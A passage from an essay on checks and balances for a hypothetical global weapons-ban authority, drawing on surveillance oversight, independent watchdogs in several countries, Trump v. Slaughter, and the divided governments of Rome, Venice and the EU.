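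An expiry date gives legislators some leverage, but an agency that can keep operating for nine months past that date can wait for them to give in. In the weapons-ban authority, the monitoring power and the tribunal's approvals should end on the same day.

Legislators also had trouble telling the public what they were voting on. Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden agreed in April to a short extension in exchange for a formal request that officials release the court's March opinion. A 2024 law gives officials 180 days to review important opinions for release. That period ended in September, but officials still had not published the opinion in early December.

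Some of the bodies that inspect the programme have also weakened. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving one member and no quorum. The FBI reportedly closed its separate internal auditing office that May. The Justice Department must still audit every FBI search for an American within 180 days, but the attorney general, who runs the department, also signs the certifications.

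### Britain, Germany and the European Court of Human Rights

Under the "double lock" in Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, a minister signs a surveillance warrant, and a judicial commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, must approve it before it takes effect. In an emergency, the warrant can take effect first and the commissioner can approve it within three working days. The commissioners' office also inspects the agencies, so commissioners can learn from its inspectors how the agencies use the warrants.

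But the double lock also depends on honest applications. For years MI5, the domestic security service, kept intercepted data without the required safeguards and did not tell the ministers and judges who were approving its warrants. It disclosed the problem in 2019. Two campaign groups took the case to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which ruled in 2023 that MI5 had acted unlawfully and that ministers should have asked more questions.

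Anyone can complain to this tribunal without first proving that an agency spied on them, and the agencies must give it the records it asks for. It can also hold a public hearing on assumed facts, where lawyers argue about whether a certain kind of surveillance would be lawful if it had happened, so the agency does not have to confirm anything. The weapons-ban authority's tribunal could do the same for the owner of the vaccine plant.

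Germany's system comes from a case that journalists brought against its foreign intelligence service. In 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the constitution's privacy protections cover foreigners abroad. Parliament then created the Independent Control Council, which began work in 2022. Six experienced federal judges approve the service's main surveillance measures in advance, and a separate staff checks how the service carries them out. A parliamentary committee elects the judges for a single term of twelve years, so the hope of reappointment can't influence their decisions. The German ruling is closer than the American rules to what a global authority would need, because it protects people's privacy whichever country they live in.

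The European Court of Human Rights set a standard for bulk interception in *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), which concerned the British system before the double lock. The judges accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk, but required "end-to-end safeguards". A body independent of the executive must approve the operation at the start, and the operation must be supervised while it runs and independently reviewed afterwards. The old system failed because a minister alone had approved the warrants, the applications did not describe the kinds of search terms analysts would use, and analysts did not need prior internal approval for terms linked to particular people.

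The judges did not require the state to notify its targets. They accepted that a complaints body open to everyone could work even better than one that depends on notification. Critics of the judgment, including one of the judges, thought it was too permissive of bulk surveillance. Britain also had to answer to a court outside the country, whereas a global authority would have only its own tribunal.

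### Catching what a one-sided hearing misses

Random audits of the underlying records are the best protection against false facts. Suppose the operations arm files 300 applications a year, and 15 contain an invented fact that looks as plausible as the true ones. A judge who reads all 300 may not notice any of the inventions. An auditor who picks 30 at random and checks them against the original records has about an 80 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 15. The arm must not know in advance which applications the auditor will pick, or be able to edit the records. The audits should also be automatic, because few targets have political allies who will demand a review. Horowitz began his review of the Page case in 2018 amid demands from Page's political allies.

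An advocate opposing the arm in every case would help with legal mistakes and might catch some factual ones. The American court received 257 applications for wiretaps and searches in 2025, about one each working day, so a small office of advocates could contest them all. The advocates would need access to the arm's files and the right to appeal. They could not contest 350,000 targets individually, but they could challenge a programme's rules and a random sample of its targets. Publishing the tribunal's legal reasoning, without names or technical details, would let people outside the hearing find mistakes both sides missed.

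To detect misuse after approval, the authority would need to log every search in a record that the surveillance arm could not alter. Reviewers discovered the American searches for protesters and donors because they could see what FBI staff had typed.

None of this would stop the arm from monitoring people without applying to the tribunal. The surveillance programme that John Ashcroft refused to reauthorize had bypassed the court since 2001, and the public learned of it from *The New York Times* in December 2005. Under a global authority, newspapers might be unable to report such a programme. The authority's monitoring equipment could require a code from the tribunal before recording anyone, and the tribunal's inspectors could make unannounced visits to look for equipment that worked without a code.

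## Do extra watchdog institutions help?

Inspectors who look for unlicensed monitoring equipment do not fit easily into any of the three classic branches. If they work for the tribunal, its judges must weigh evidence that their own staff collected. If they work for the operations arm, they inspect their own colleagues. If they work for the assembly, its majority can stop inspections that embarrass a commander it supports. Many recent constitutions give jobs like this to separate bodies, such as electoral commissions, auditors and anti-corruption offices.

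The usual argument for watchdog institutions is that each branch has a stake in what is being checked. Legislators who write the election rules want to be re-elected, and ministers who run the count may be candidates. An audit or a corruption inquiry may implicate the people who ordered it. In *Why a Fourth Branch?* (2021), the legal scholar Mark Tushnet calls this a problem of "conflict or convergence of interest". A president's allies in the legislature will protect him, as Levinson and Pildes argued, while his opponents will exaggerate what he has done. Judges are better placed to be fair, but they have no staff to count ballots or trace payments.

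The legal scholar Tarunabh Khaitan (2023), in *A Fourth Branch of the State?*, defines a "guarantor institution" as a constitutional body created to give a credible and lasting guarantee of one rule that is not self-enforcing. A rule is self-enforcing if powerful people want it obeyed. For example, an assembly's majority will make sure that majority votes count, but it may not want to follow a rule that it publish its expenses. Khaitan says a guarantor institution needs both "expressive" capacity, such as the ability to issue a finding, and "material" capacity, such as the ability to run a polling station or search an office.

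The commander of the weapons-ban authority has every reason to find other people's weapons, so he or she would largely enforce that part of the ban without a watchdog. The commander would not have the same incentive to enforce it in the authority's own laboratories, so a separate inspectorate for them is the most obvious guarantor to create.

### Designing a watchdog

In *The New Separation of Powers* (2000), Ackerman proposed an "integrity branch" to fight corruption. He thought elected politicians could not be trusted with the job, because even those who take no bribes may find a slush fund useful for holding a coalition together. The branch's members would have very high salaries that legislators could not cut, and their careers would never place them under someone they had investigated. The constitution would also guarantee the branch a fixed share of government revenue, because politicians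 could otherwise take away its staff even if they could not cut its members' salaries.

Ackerman cited Hong Kong and Singapore as places where a separate anti-corruption agency had worked very well. But he conceded in a footnote that both were autocracies at the time, and that both agencies reported directly to the ruler and depended on his enthusiasm. These cases show that a ruler can clean up the officials below him, but they don't show that an agency can restrain the ruler. An anti-corruption office that reported to the commander might catch every inspector who took a bribe and never investigate the commander.

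Khaitan adds that a constitution should protect a guarantor's non-partisanship, mandate and staffing as well as its budget, since a government will want to undermine all of these. Appointment is the hardest to get right. Requiring a supermajority gives the opposition a say but also lets it block every candidate. A long single term, like that of the German judges who approve surveillance, protects a watchdog's independence but keeps a bad appointee in office longer. Giving a watchdog the power to punish, rather than only report, makes it harder to ignore but increases the incentive to capture it.

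Three systems made these choices as follows:

| Watchdog | Who chooses its members | Term | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's Public Protector | 60 per cent of the National Assembly | 7 years, not renewable | Investigate, report, order a remedy |
| Venezuela's "citizen power" | Two thirds of the National Assembly, from a nominating committee's lists | 7 years | Prosecute, audit, investigate abuses of rights |
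| Taiwan's Control Yuan | President nominates, legislature approves | 6 years | Audit, censure, bring officials before a disciplinary court |

Venezuela had the strictest appointment rule of the three, and its watchdogs ended up the least independent.

### South Africa: the same office under two people

Chapter 9 of South Africa's 1996 constitution created several independent bodies, including the Electoral Commission, the Auditor-General and the Public Protector, who investigates misconduct in government. In March 2014 the Public Protector, Thuli Madonsela, reported on building work at President Jacob Zuma's private home in Nkandla. The state was paying for security improvements that she expected to cost 246 million rand. She found that they included a swimming pool, a cattle enclosure, a chicken run and an amphitheatre, and told Zuma to repay a reasonable part of the cost of anything unrelated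 to security.

Zuma did not pay. His police minister concluded that he owed nothing, partly because firefighters could use the water in the pool, and the National Assembly, where Zuma's party had a majority, accepted this. Two opposition parties then sued. On 31 March 2016 the Constitutional Court ruled unanimously that officials must either comply with a remedy the Public Protector has ordered or persuade a court to set it aside. The judges found that both Zuma and the National Assembly had breached the constitution, and Zuma repaid about 7.8 million rand. Days after the ruling, the Assembly voted down a motion to impeach him by 233 votes to 143.

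Madonsela could investigate a president whom the legislature was protecting, which is what a watchdog is for. But her finding had little effect for two years, until opposition parties took it to a court whose orders Zuma was willing to obey. He also led a party that had to face voters. A global authority would need someone able to take a watchdog's findings to court, as the opposition parties did. Any member country, and any minority in the assembly above a modest size, should be able to ask the tribunal to enforce them.

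Madonsela's successor, Busisiwe Mkhwebane, took office in October 2016 with the same powers. Courts set aside several of her reports. In one, she had tried to make Parliament change the central bank's constitutional mandate, and in 2019 the Constitutional Court upheld an order that she pay part of the bank's legal costs herself because she had acted in bad faith. The National Assembly removed her for misconduct and incompetence in September 2023, about a month before her term was due to end. The vote was 318 to 43, well over the required two thirds.

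In *Institutions Protecting Democracy*, Tushnet (2018) draws on an earlier South African corruption inquiry to conclude that such bodies must be independent of other political actors but also somewhat accountable to them. The two-thirds rule for removal provided both, though it worked slowly. It would have protected Madonsela from Zuma's party, which held slightly less than two thirds of the seats after the 2014 election, and it still allowed Mkhwebane's removal once several parties agreed. Court review of individual reports worked faster and limited the damage while Mkhwebane remained in office.

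### Venezuela: watchdogs chosen by the people they watched

Venezuela's 1999 constitution added an electoral power and a citizen power to the usual three. The citizen power consisted of a prosecutor general, a comptroller general to audit public money, and a human rights ombudsman. Hugo Chávez borrowed the idea from Simón Bolívar, who had proposed a "moral power" in 1819.

A committee drawn from different parts of society was supposed to nominate candidates. The assembly that had written the constitution skipped this step and named the first officials itself. In 2000 the new legislature, in which Chávez's supporters had a majority, passed a law giving nominations to a committee made up mostly of legislators. That December the legislature chose Isaías Rodríguez, Chávez's vice-president, as prosecutor general.

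By December 2014 Venezuela's ruling party no longer had two thirds of the seats in the legislature. The Supreme Tribunal, which Chávez's allies had packed ten years earlier, ruled that a simple majority was enough to make the appointments. The legislature then filled all three posts with the government's choices. Each captured institution made the next one easier to capture, as had happened with the courts and the decree powers.

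One of the officials chosen in 2014 eventually resisted. In March 2017 the prosecutor general, Luisa Ortega Díaz, said publicly that the Supreme Tribunal had broken the constitutional order by taking over the legislature's powers. In August a new constituent assembly full of government supporters dismissed her and gave her job to the ombudsman, Tarek William Saab. Her post gave her a platform for four months, but no other branch was both willing and able to protect her.

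The captured watchdogs also made it easier to keep the government's rivals out of elections. The comptroller could ban people from public office for financial misconduct, and used this power to keep Leopoldo López out of the 2008 race for mayor of greater Caracas. In 2023 the office announced a fifteen-year ban on María Corina Machado, then the leading opposition candidate for president. A ban from an auditor can pass for law enforcement, so it can look less dictatorial than one the government imposes directly.

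### Taiwan: a fourth and a fifth power

The Chinese revolutionary Sun Yat-sen proposed a government of five powers in 1906. He kept the usual three and added two from imperial China: an examination power to select officials on merit, and a control power modelled on the censors who reported on misconduct. He thought Western legislatures used their power to investigate and impeach to make the executive submit to them, so he wanted to give that power to someone who did not also make the laws.

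The Republic of China adopted the five powers in its 1947 constitution and took them to Taiwan. For decades, the same party ran all five branches under martial law, so the number of branches made little difference. Taiwan is now a competitive democracy. The 29 members of its Control Yuan audit public spending and investigate officials. They can impeach most officials, but a separate disciplinary court decides the punishment. Constitutional changes in the 1990s removed their power to impeach the president, who nominates them.

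Competition between parties has caused a different problem. From early 2005 until August 2008, the Control Yuan had no members because an opposition majority in the legislature would not vote on the president's nominees. In 2020, President Tsai Ing-wen nominated her former chief of staff, Chen Chu, to lead it, and legislators fought over the choice on the chamber floor. In January 2025, another opposition majority cut most of the Control Yuan's operating expenses, much as Ackerman had feared politicians would. The members' terms ran out at the end of July 2026, and the president again needed an opposition majority's consent to replace them.

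A watchdog with no members is less dangerous than one controlled by the people it oversees, but those people may be happy with either. In the weapons-ban authority, watchdog members should stay in office until their successors arrive. If a seat is still contested after a few months, it should be filled by a neutral procedure, such as drawing lots among qualified candidates.

### Trump v. Slaughter

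The United States has many agencies that Congress tried to keep at a distance from the president. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, has five commissioners with seven-year terms, whom the president could dismiss only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Donald Trump dismissed its two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that he could do so. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, which had protected FTC commissioners since 1935.

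Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the constitution gives the whole executive power to one president so that voters know whom to blame and dismiss. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies for billions of dollars under some 80 statutes. He concluded that officials with such powers must answer to the president. Roberts also doubted that such officials had ever been independent of politics, since those whom the president cannot dismiss tend to depend more on Congress.

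Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied for the dissenters that accountability to the president is only one of several values, including stability and impartiality. The president already had influence, because he could choose the FTC's chair, shape its budget and remove commissioners who neglected their work. Without protection from dismissal, she warned, other safeguards weaken too. A president can get around a rule requiring members from both parties by dismissing everyone from the other party. He could then use the agency to punish his enemies and reward his friends.

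Roberts's argument depends on voters holding the leader accountable. In a global authority without voters, if every watchdog answered to the commander, the commander would answer to nobody. Sotomayor's argument relies less on elections, but the protection she defended came from an ordinary statute, so a court that read the constitution differently could strike it down. By Khaitan's definition, the FTC was never a guarantor institution, because the constitution protected neither the agency nor the rules it enforced.

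Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried that it gave the president the agencies' law-making and judicial powers. Congress had delegated those powers by simple majority, perhaps because it believed the president would not control the agencies, but it would need two thirds of each house to take the powers back over a veto. The same could happen in the weapons-ban authority if a watchdog gained broad powers and the commander then took control of it.

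The ruling still leaves room for other arrangements, because the majority did not rule on every independent body and mentioned the Federal Reserve, the central bank, as a possible exception. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* reports that, on the same day, the justices found that Trump had not given a Federal Reserve governor he wanted to dismiss a chance to argue her case. Roberts also distinguished executive power from gathering information for Congress, so a watchdog that only investigates and reports may be easier to protect.

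### More checks, or more posts to capture?

Suppose the commander is abusing his power, and each honest watchdog has a 30 per cent chance of discovering and reporting it. Three honest watchdogs working independently would expose him 66 per cent of the time, and six would do so 88 per cent of the time. Now suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that he controls whoever appoints them, and that the watchdogs he controls keep quiet:

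| | Three watchdogs | Six watchdogs |
|---|---|---|
| One body appoints them all | 39% | 53% |
| A different body appoints each one | 45% | 70% |

If one body appoints all the watchdogs, the chance of exposure cannot exceed 60 per cent, however many there are. If separate bodies appoint them, each extra watchdog raises that chance, as long as the commander's control of one body does not make control of the others more likely. In Venezuela, control of one body did make control of the others more likely.

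Extra watchdogs can help the commander if they have the power to punish people, because he then needs to control only one of them to attack his opponents. With three separate appointing bodies, he has a 78 per cent chance of controlling at least one watchdog, and with six he has a 95 per cent chance. The authority could therefore have several watchdogs that can investigate and publish, but should require wider agreement before any of them can ban or punish someone. If two of three had to agree, his chance of controlling enough of them would fall to 35 per cent. Letting the tribunal review each punishment would reduce the danger further, unless he controlled the tribunal as well.

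Tushnet (2021), in *The New Fourth Branch*, raises the possibility that these institutions work best in systems with stable, competing parties, which need them least. They might also weaken the older checks, since a legislator who can leave an awkward inquiry to the Public Protector has less reason to start one. Some of the electoral, audit and anti-corruption bodies he studies undermined democracy instead of protecting it. South Africa and Venezuela fit his first worry fairly well, since Madonsela had opposition parties and independent courts to help her, and Ortega Díaz had neither by the time she spoke out.

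Several blocs of member countries could each appoint and pay a small team to inspect the authority's own laboratories, with the right to enter without notice and publish what it finds. One honest team would be enough to expose a hidden weapon. The operations arm could still turn a team away, but the inspectors could report the refusal the same day, and the blocs could then withdraw the staff and money that the arm still needed from them.

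## What made Rome's and Venice's divided governments last?

The divided governments of Rome and Venice were among the longest-lasting in history. Rome's lasted more than four centuries, from about 509 BC until the civil wars of the first century BC. The Roman senate could withhold support from a general in the field, much as blocs could withhold staff and money from the operations arm. Venice chose its head of state by the same elaborate procedure from 1268 until the republic fell to Napoleon in 1797.

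The classic explanation is the "mixed constitution". The Greek historian Polybius argued in the second century BC, in *The Histories* (1923 translation), that every simple form of government decays from within, as iron rusts. A king's heirs become tyrants. The nobles who overthrow them rule well, but their own heirs become greedy. The people then set up a democracy, which turns into mob rule until a single ruler takes over again. Polybius thought a mixed government could hold off this cycle if its kingly, aristocratic and popular parts each had enough power to stop the others.

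A mixed constitution differs slightly from a separation of powers because it divides power among social groups instead of functions. The Roman senate, which represented the aristocracy, controlled spending, dealt with foreign embassies and investigated serious crimes.

### Who could block whom in Rome

Each year Roman voters elected two consuls, who led the armies. Polybius wrote that a consul on campaign looked like a king, but that his soldiers got no grain, clothing or pay without the senate's consent. When his year ended, the senate could replace him or leave him in command. The people could reject any peace treaty he made, and he had to account to them for his actions when he left office.

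Rome's senate had to worry about the tribunes, ten officials whom ordinary citizens elected each year. A single tribune could stop the senate from deciding anything, or even from meeting. The popular assemblies could also pass laws that reduced the senate's powers. But citizens had reason not to provoke the senate, because it controlled valuable public contracts and its members judged most of the important civil cases.

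Each consul could veto his colleague and normally had his own army of two Roman legions and a share of the allied troops. A consul who tried to seize power would therefore have faced an equal force under his colleague. When the consuls combined their armies, they used the alternate-day command that Schelling mentioned. This arrangement ended in one of Rome's worst defeats, at Cannae in 216 BC. The one-year term gave consuls a reason for restraint, since each would soon be an ordinary senator living under his successors.

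Rome took a risk by letting any one of its ten tribunes stop public business. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of blocking a useful measure, there was a 65 per cent chance that at least one would block it. The system worked only while tribunes used the veto sparingly.

Polybius may have made Rome's system look tidier than it was. The historian Frank Walbank warned that Polybius sometimes forced his material into too neat a scheme. Polybius was also a friend of the leading aristocrat Scipio Aemilianus, as *Polybius on the Consuls* notes, so he saw Rome largely from the senate's side.

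### How the Roman checks broke down

In 133 BC a tribune, Tiberius Gracchus, proposed taking public land from large holders and giving it to poor citizens. Another tribune, Marcus Octavius, vetoed the bill. Gracchus persuaded the assembly to dismiss Octavius, a step with no known precedent, and the bill became law. When Gracchus sought a second term, a group of senators and their followers clubbed him to death.

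Later politicians copied both sides. In 121 BC a consul with the senate's backing used force against Tiberius's brother Gaius, who died along with many supporters. In 67 BC a tribune tried to veto a vast naval command intended for the general Pompey. He gave way after 17 of the 35 tribes voted to dismiss him, one short of a majority. In 59 BC Julius Caesar's supporters drove his fellow consul out of the forum, and the colleague spent most of the year at home, announcing bad omens that Caesar ignored.

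Broken rules explain how the vetoes lost their force, but many historians look to the army to explain how one man could conquer the city. In 107 BC the consul Gaius Marius recruited volunteers who owned no property, and such soldiers came to rely on their general for land when they left the army. In 88 BC the assembly transferred command of an eastern war from the consul Sulla to Marius, so Sulla marched on Rome. All but one of his senior officers deserted him, but the soldiers followed because they wanted the plunder from the war.

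Rome's expansion weakened the older controls on generals. One-year commands were too short for distant wars, and Caesar kept his command in Gaul for about nine years. Conquest also gave generals money of their own. When Sulla's enemies in Rome outlawed him, he paid his army partly with treasure from Greek temples, so the senate's control of supplies no longer restrained him.

Inequality is the fourth explanation. Poor citizens supported reforming tribunes and enlisted with generals, although historians disagree about how many small farmers had lost their land by 133 BC. Rome had also survived earlier conflicts over debt and land without civil war. Armies loyal to their generals seem to be the most direct cause, since Sulla and Caesar both used them to take power, but inequality and expansion help explain why those armies existed.

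Polybius partly foresaw the trouble. He wrote that a common danger from abroad made the parts of the state cooperate, and he trusted the checks to restrain them when the danger passed. But later in the same book, he predicted that a state with "uncontested sovereignty" would grow extravagant and its citizens would compete too fiercely for office. He expected mob rule to follow and paid little attention to the armies. A single stabilizing authority would have uncontested sovereignty from the start.

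After winning the last of the civil wars, Augustus kept the consuls, the senate and the tribunes. But he took a tribune's powers for life without holding the office, and commanded the provinces where most of the legions were. Checking that every Roman institution still existed would not have revealed this concentration of power. A global authority should therefore forbid anyone to hold the powers of two branches, whatever their title.

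### How Venice chose its doge

Venice's head of state, the doge, served for life. For more than two centuries before 1032, most doges came from three dynasties. After a crowd killed one in 1172, the leading merchant families set up a Great Council that gradually took control of the election. From 1268 the council used a procedure with ten rounds, which Molinari (2019), in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*, sets out as follows:

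| Round | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lot, from the Great Council | 30 people |
| 2 | Lot | 9 |
| 3 | Vote, with 7 of the 9 approving each choice | 40 |
| 4 | Lot | 12 |
| 5 | Vote, with 9 of the 12 approving | 25 |
| 6 | Lot | 9 |
| 7 | Vote, with 7 of the 9 approving | 45 |
| 8 | Lot | 11 |
| 9 | Vote, with 9 of the 11 approving | 41 |
| 10 | Vote, with 25 of the 41 approving | The doge |

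In the first such election, according to an account reproduced in Fordham's *The Chronicles of Venice*, eight of the 12 agreed in round five. The electors hid slips of parchment in balls of wax, and starting in the fourth round, an eleven-year-old drew them from a hat. No family could have two members on the same committee, and a nominee's relatives could not vote. The electors stayed in the palace behind boarded windows until they finished. The first nine rounds took about three days on average, but in 1618 the electors needed 30 days to choose a doge.

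A candidate who wanted to bribe the final 41 electors could not know who they would be. The votes between the lotteries let popular candidates keep an advantage. Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, modelled a council divided into two factions. Their formula gives each faction these chances in a large council, compared with a simple majority vote and with drawing one voter's ballot at random:

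| Faction's share of the council | Simple majority | Venetian procedure | One random ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 7% | 20% |
| 40% | 0% | 33% | 40% |
| 60% | 100% | 67% | 60% |
| 80% | 100% | 93% | 80% |

A candidate who bribed 60 per cent of the council would always win a simple majority vote, but would lose about a third of the time under Venice's rules. The drawback is that a candidate who bribed only 20 per cent would have a small chance of winning instead of none.

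Minority factions had some power too. In round three, any three of the nine electors could block a choice. In a council of 480, a faction of 138 could probably force its rivals to negotiate at some stage. Mowbray and Gollmann also found that if a winning doge divided a fixed reward among his supporters, each supporter's expected share was largest when the faction made up about three quarters of the council. This gave candidates a reason to build broad alliances.

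Using a simpler model, Molinari found that lotteries help small minorities more than supermajorities do, because a small faction may do well in the draw but never has enough votes to block a supermajority. Larger minorities gain more from supermajorities. Coggins and Perali (1998), in *64% Majority Rule in Ducal Venice*, found that the final threshold matched a formula for avoiding voting cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They argued that this contributed to Venice's long stability.

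The procedure probably deserves only part of the credit. Of the 43 doges before 1268, seven came from the previous doge's family, compared with two of the 75 afterwards. But Mowbray and Gollmann trace the change to the eleventh century, when Venice stopped doges from appointing a co-ruler who would succeed them. Genoa adopted an elaborate system of lotteries and votes in 1528, but Molinari concludes in *Much ado about nothing* that the system was too heavily biased to bring harmony to the nobility.

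The lottery was also easy to rig. In later elections, the boy who drew the lots was the first one a particular official saw after praying at St Mark's on election day, so a faction could have trained a boy to cheat and sent him to the right door.

### The doge's oath and the Council of Ten

Venice limited its doge mainly through the oath he swore on taking office. The oath forbade him to seize state property or preside over cases against himself, and he needed the approval of six councillors for important decisions. The Great Council added new limits each time a doge died. It elected five "correctors" to revise the oath before the next election, as Giovanni Florio describes in *Ateneo Veneto* (2025). There was no sitting doge to resist the changes, and any candidate had to accept them.

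In 1501 the correctors introduced a fine of a thousand ducats for any doge who left Venice without permission. They also created a body to investigate each doge after his death and penalize breaches of his oath. In 1688 the republic elected Francesco Morosini as doge while he was commanding its fleet against the Ottomans. He died on a later campaign, in January 1694, and the following month the Great Council barred future doges from commanding the fleet.

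A doge who ignored the oath had to face the Council of Ten, which Venice created in 1310 to hunt down the supporters of a failed revolt. According to *The Council of Ten and the Inquisitors of the State* (2019), its seventeen members were the doge, his six councillors and ten others who served for a year. Venice did not separate legislative, executive and judicial functions, and History Walks Venice cites the Ten as an example of a body with all three kinds of power.

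In April 1355 Doge Marino Falier, in office for less than a year, joined a plot to kill leading nobles and make himself sole ruler. After some of the plotters revealed the plan, the Council of Ten brought in extra nobles for the trial and had him beheaded on 17 April, two days after the planned rising. The Ten had its own police, and Falier had no army that would fight for him. He had also threatened the whole nobility at once, which in Weingast's game makes joint resistance easier. The commander of a global authority's operations arm, by contrast, would control most of its force and could threaten one bloc at a time.

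The Ten could remove a doge, but it was dangerous itself. It gradually took over much of Venice's foreign policy and finances. In 1539 it chose three of its members to pursue people who leaked state secrets, according to Da Mosto's *Inquisitori di Stato* (1937). The three became the permanent State Inquisitors, and Mutinelli writes that they could pass sentence if they were unanimous. In 1622 the Ten executed a senator, Antonio Foscarini, on false evidence that he had met foreign agents, then publicly cleared him within a year.

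Outsiders checked the Ten in two ways. At least one state attorney had to attend its meetings, and History Walks Venice's *Consiglio dei Dieci* explains that he could not vote but could suspend its decisions and accuse a member of acting illegally. The Great Council could also withhold its votes, and in 1582 it refused to elect the additional members who then sat with the Ten. The Ten soon lost control of finance and diplomacy to the Venetian senate.

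### How the ruling class closed itself off

The Great Council could restrain the doge and the Ten, but few Venetians could join it. It had been fairly open at first. Puga and Trefler (2014), in *International Trade and Institutional Change*, found that families absent in the early 1260s held 13 per cent of the seats by the mid-1290s. Many of these new families had recently grown rich from trade, while some old families were losing seats.

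In 1297 Venice's Great Council adopted rules that favoured existing members, and by 1323 membership was hereditary. About 1.2 per cent of families dropped out each year before this closure of the council, compared with 0.14 per cent afterwards.

Puga and Trefler explain the timing with a model in which outsiders revolt only if they can win. In a made-up example, each council member is as strong as three outsiders, members are 20 per cent of the population, and another 50 per cent hope to join. Closing the council would anger only the hopefuls, and the members would defeat them by 60 to 50. Barring outsiders from the best trade would anger all the other 80 per cent, and the members would lose by 60 to 80. If the members first admitted enough of the strongest outsiders to raise their own share of the population to 26 per cent, they would win by 78 to 74.

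Venice followed much the same sequence. The council roughly doubled as its membership closed. Of the 257 families on the council in 1323, 107 had held no seats in the mid-1290s. The nobles then restricted trade. Only they could bid for the state galleys that carried the most valuable goods, and a law of 1324 barred merchants from shipping goods worth more than their assessed wealth.

Puga and Trefler checked the effect in surviving contracts between investors and travelling merchants. Commoners took part in 51 per cent of the contracts from 1241 to 1261, 27 per cent of those from 1310 to 1323, and only one of the 34 from 1324 to 1342. The last sample is small, and commoners still traded cheaper goods on less profitable routes. But the share of contracts involving commoners also fell from 16 to 3 per cent in the records of a single notary who worked before and after 1324.

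Poorer nobles still had some protection. In 1367 they used their votes to require the Great Council's approval of candidates for government jobs, which rich families had been handing to their clients. Commoners had no such votes. Venice's checks protected members of the ruling class from one another. This helped the republic last but did not make it accountable to everyone else.

An authority with advanced weapons could exclude far more people. If each insider were as strong as a thousand outsiders, the model implies that a ruling group of one person in a thousand could shut out everyone else.

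### What a global authority could copy

Rome and Venice attract attention because they lasted, so they may make divided government look safer than it is. Suppose 200 cities each had a divided government with a 1 per cent chance of collapsing every year. Each would have only a 0.7 per cent chance of lasting 500 years, but the chance that at least one lasted that long would be 73 per cent. Admirers of a surviving city might then credit its constitution for survival that was partly luck.

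Both states also had foreign rivals for most of their history, which sometimes helped people outside the ruling class. In 1381 Venice admitted new families to its closed Great Council to reward their help in a war against Genoa. A global authority would have no foreign wars to win, so it would have less reason to reward outsiders. Each ruling class also lived in one city, where its members met constantly and often intermarried. Members of a world assembly would find it harder to know whom to trust or to notice that a colleague had suddenly become rich.

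The easiest practice to copy is Venice's revision of the doge's oath whenever the office fell vacant. The assembly could elect a small committee to revise the commander's powers at each vacancy, and fixed terms would make vacancies regular. Another body could investigate each former commander, and the commander's pension would depend on the result. These measures would work only if commanders left on time, so the assembly should also control the enforcement arm's pay and supplies, as the Roman senate controlled those of its armies before the generals found other income.

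The authority could use lotteries to choose auditors, or the committee that nominates a commander. No country should have more than one seat on such a committee, as Venice allowed only one member from each family. To prevent a rigged draw, five bodies could each submit a secret number from 0 to 99. Officials would open all five together, add them and use the last two digits of the total. If even one body picked its number at random and kept it secret, the others could not control the result.

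The assembly should not decide who may join it, because its members could close it to newcomers, as the Venetian nobles did. The founding rules could require every country to replace its representatives after a fixed term. Even then, if only assembly members could challenge the commander, the owner of the vaccine plant might be no better off than a Venetian commoner. Anyone the inspectors harm should therefore be able to bring a case to the tribunal without a member's permission.

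## What does the European Union show about dividing an authority above states?

The European Union (EU) divides power among institutions that make law for 27 countries. EU law takes priority over national law, and no member government can change it alone. Companies and individuals can challenge the EU's decisions in court without a government's permission. The legal scholar Cinnirella (2025) places the EU between a full federation and an international organization.

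Four institutions do most of the work. The Commission has one member from each country, who must not take orders from home. The Council consists of ministers from the national governments. Voters elect the Parliament, and each country has a judge on the Court of Justice. They share the main tasks like this:

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Proposing laws | The Commission, in almost every field |
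| Enacting laws | The Council and Parliament together in most fields, the Council alone in some |
| Enforcing laws | Mostly national authorities; the Commission can sue a country that fails to act, and fines companies that break competition law |
| Judging | The Court of Justice, the lower General Court, and national courts |

The European Union's institutions do not match the three classic branches. The Commission drafts laws, investigates cartels and fines their members. The Council makes laws and runs much of foreign policy. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone compared the Union to a mixed constitution, like Rome's, because the Council represents governments, the Parliament represents voters and the Commission represents the Union as a whole.

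The Commission's power to propose laws is a strong check on the Council. If the Commission rejects a change to its draft, the Council can usually make that change only by a unanimous vote. But the Parliament cannot introduce a law to restrain the Commission and can only ask the Commission to propose one. In a global enforcement authority, an operations arm with the same power could keep any limit on itself off the assembly's agenda, so the assembly and the tribunal would need to be able to propose rules too.

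### Institutional balance

Article 13 of the Treaty on European Union requires each institution to stay within the powers the treaties give it and to cooperate sincerely with the others. The Court of Justice calls the underlying principle "institutional balance". It protects whatever division of power the member countries have agreed on, even an unequal one, and they can change that division by amending the treaties.

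The idea goes back to the 1958 case *Meroni*. The High Authority, the Commission's forerunner in the coal and steel industry, charged steelmakers a levy to subsidize imported scrap metal and let two private bodies run the scheme. An Italian steelmaker, Meroni, contested its bill and won. The Court ruled that the High Authority could not delegate powers it did not have, or exempt the private bodies from duties it had itself, such as giving reasons for decisions. It could delegate clearly defined tasks, but not wide discretion, because that would give political choices to people the treaty had not made responsible for them.

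The High Authority lost that case, but the Commission later relied on the ruling to resist creating powerful independent agencies. The Court has since relaxed the rule. In 2014 it let the EU's securities regulator ban certain risky trades in an emergency, because the law set precise conditions for doing so. In the weapons-ban authority, a strict version of *Meroni* would stop the operations arm from handing its inspections to a contractor that the tribunal could not question.

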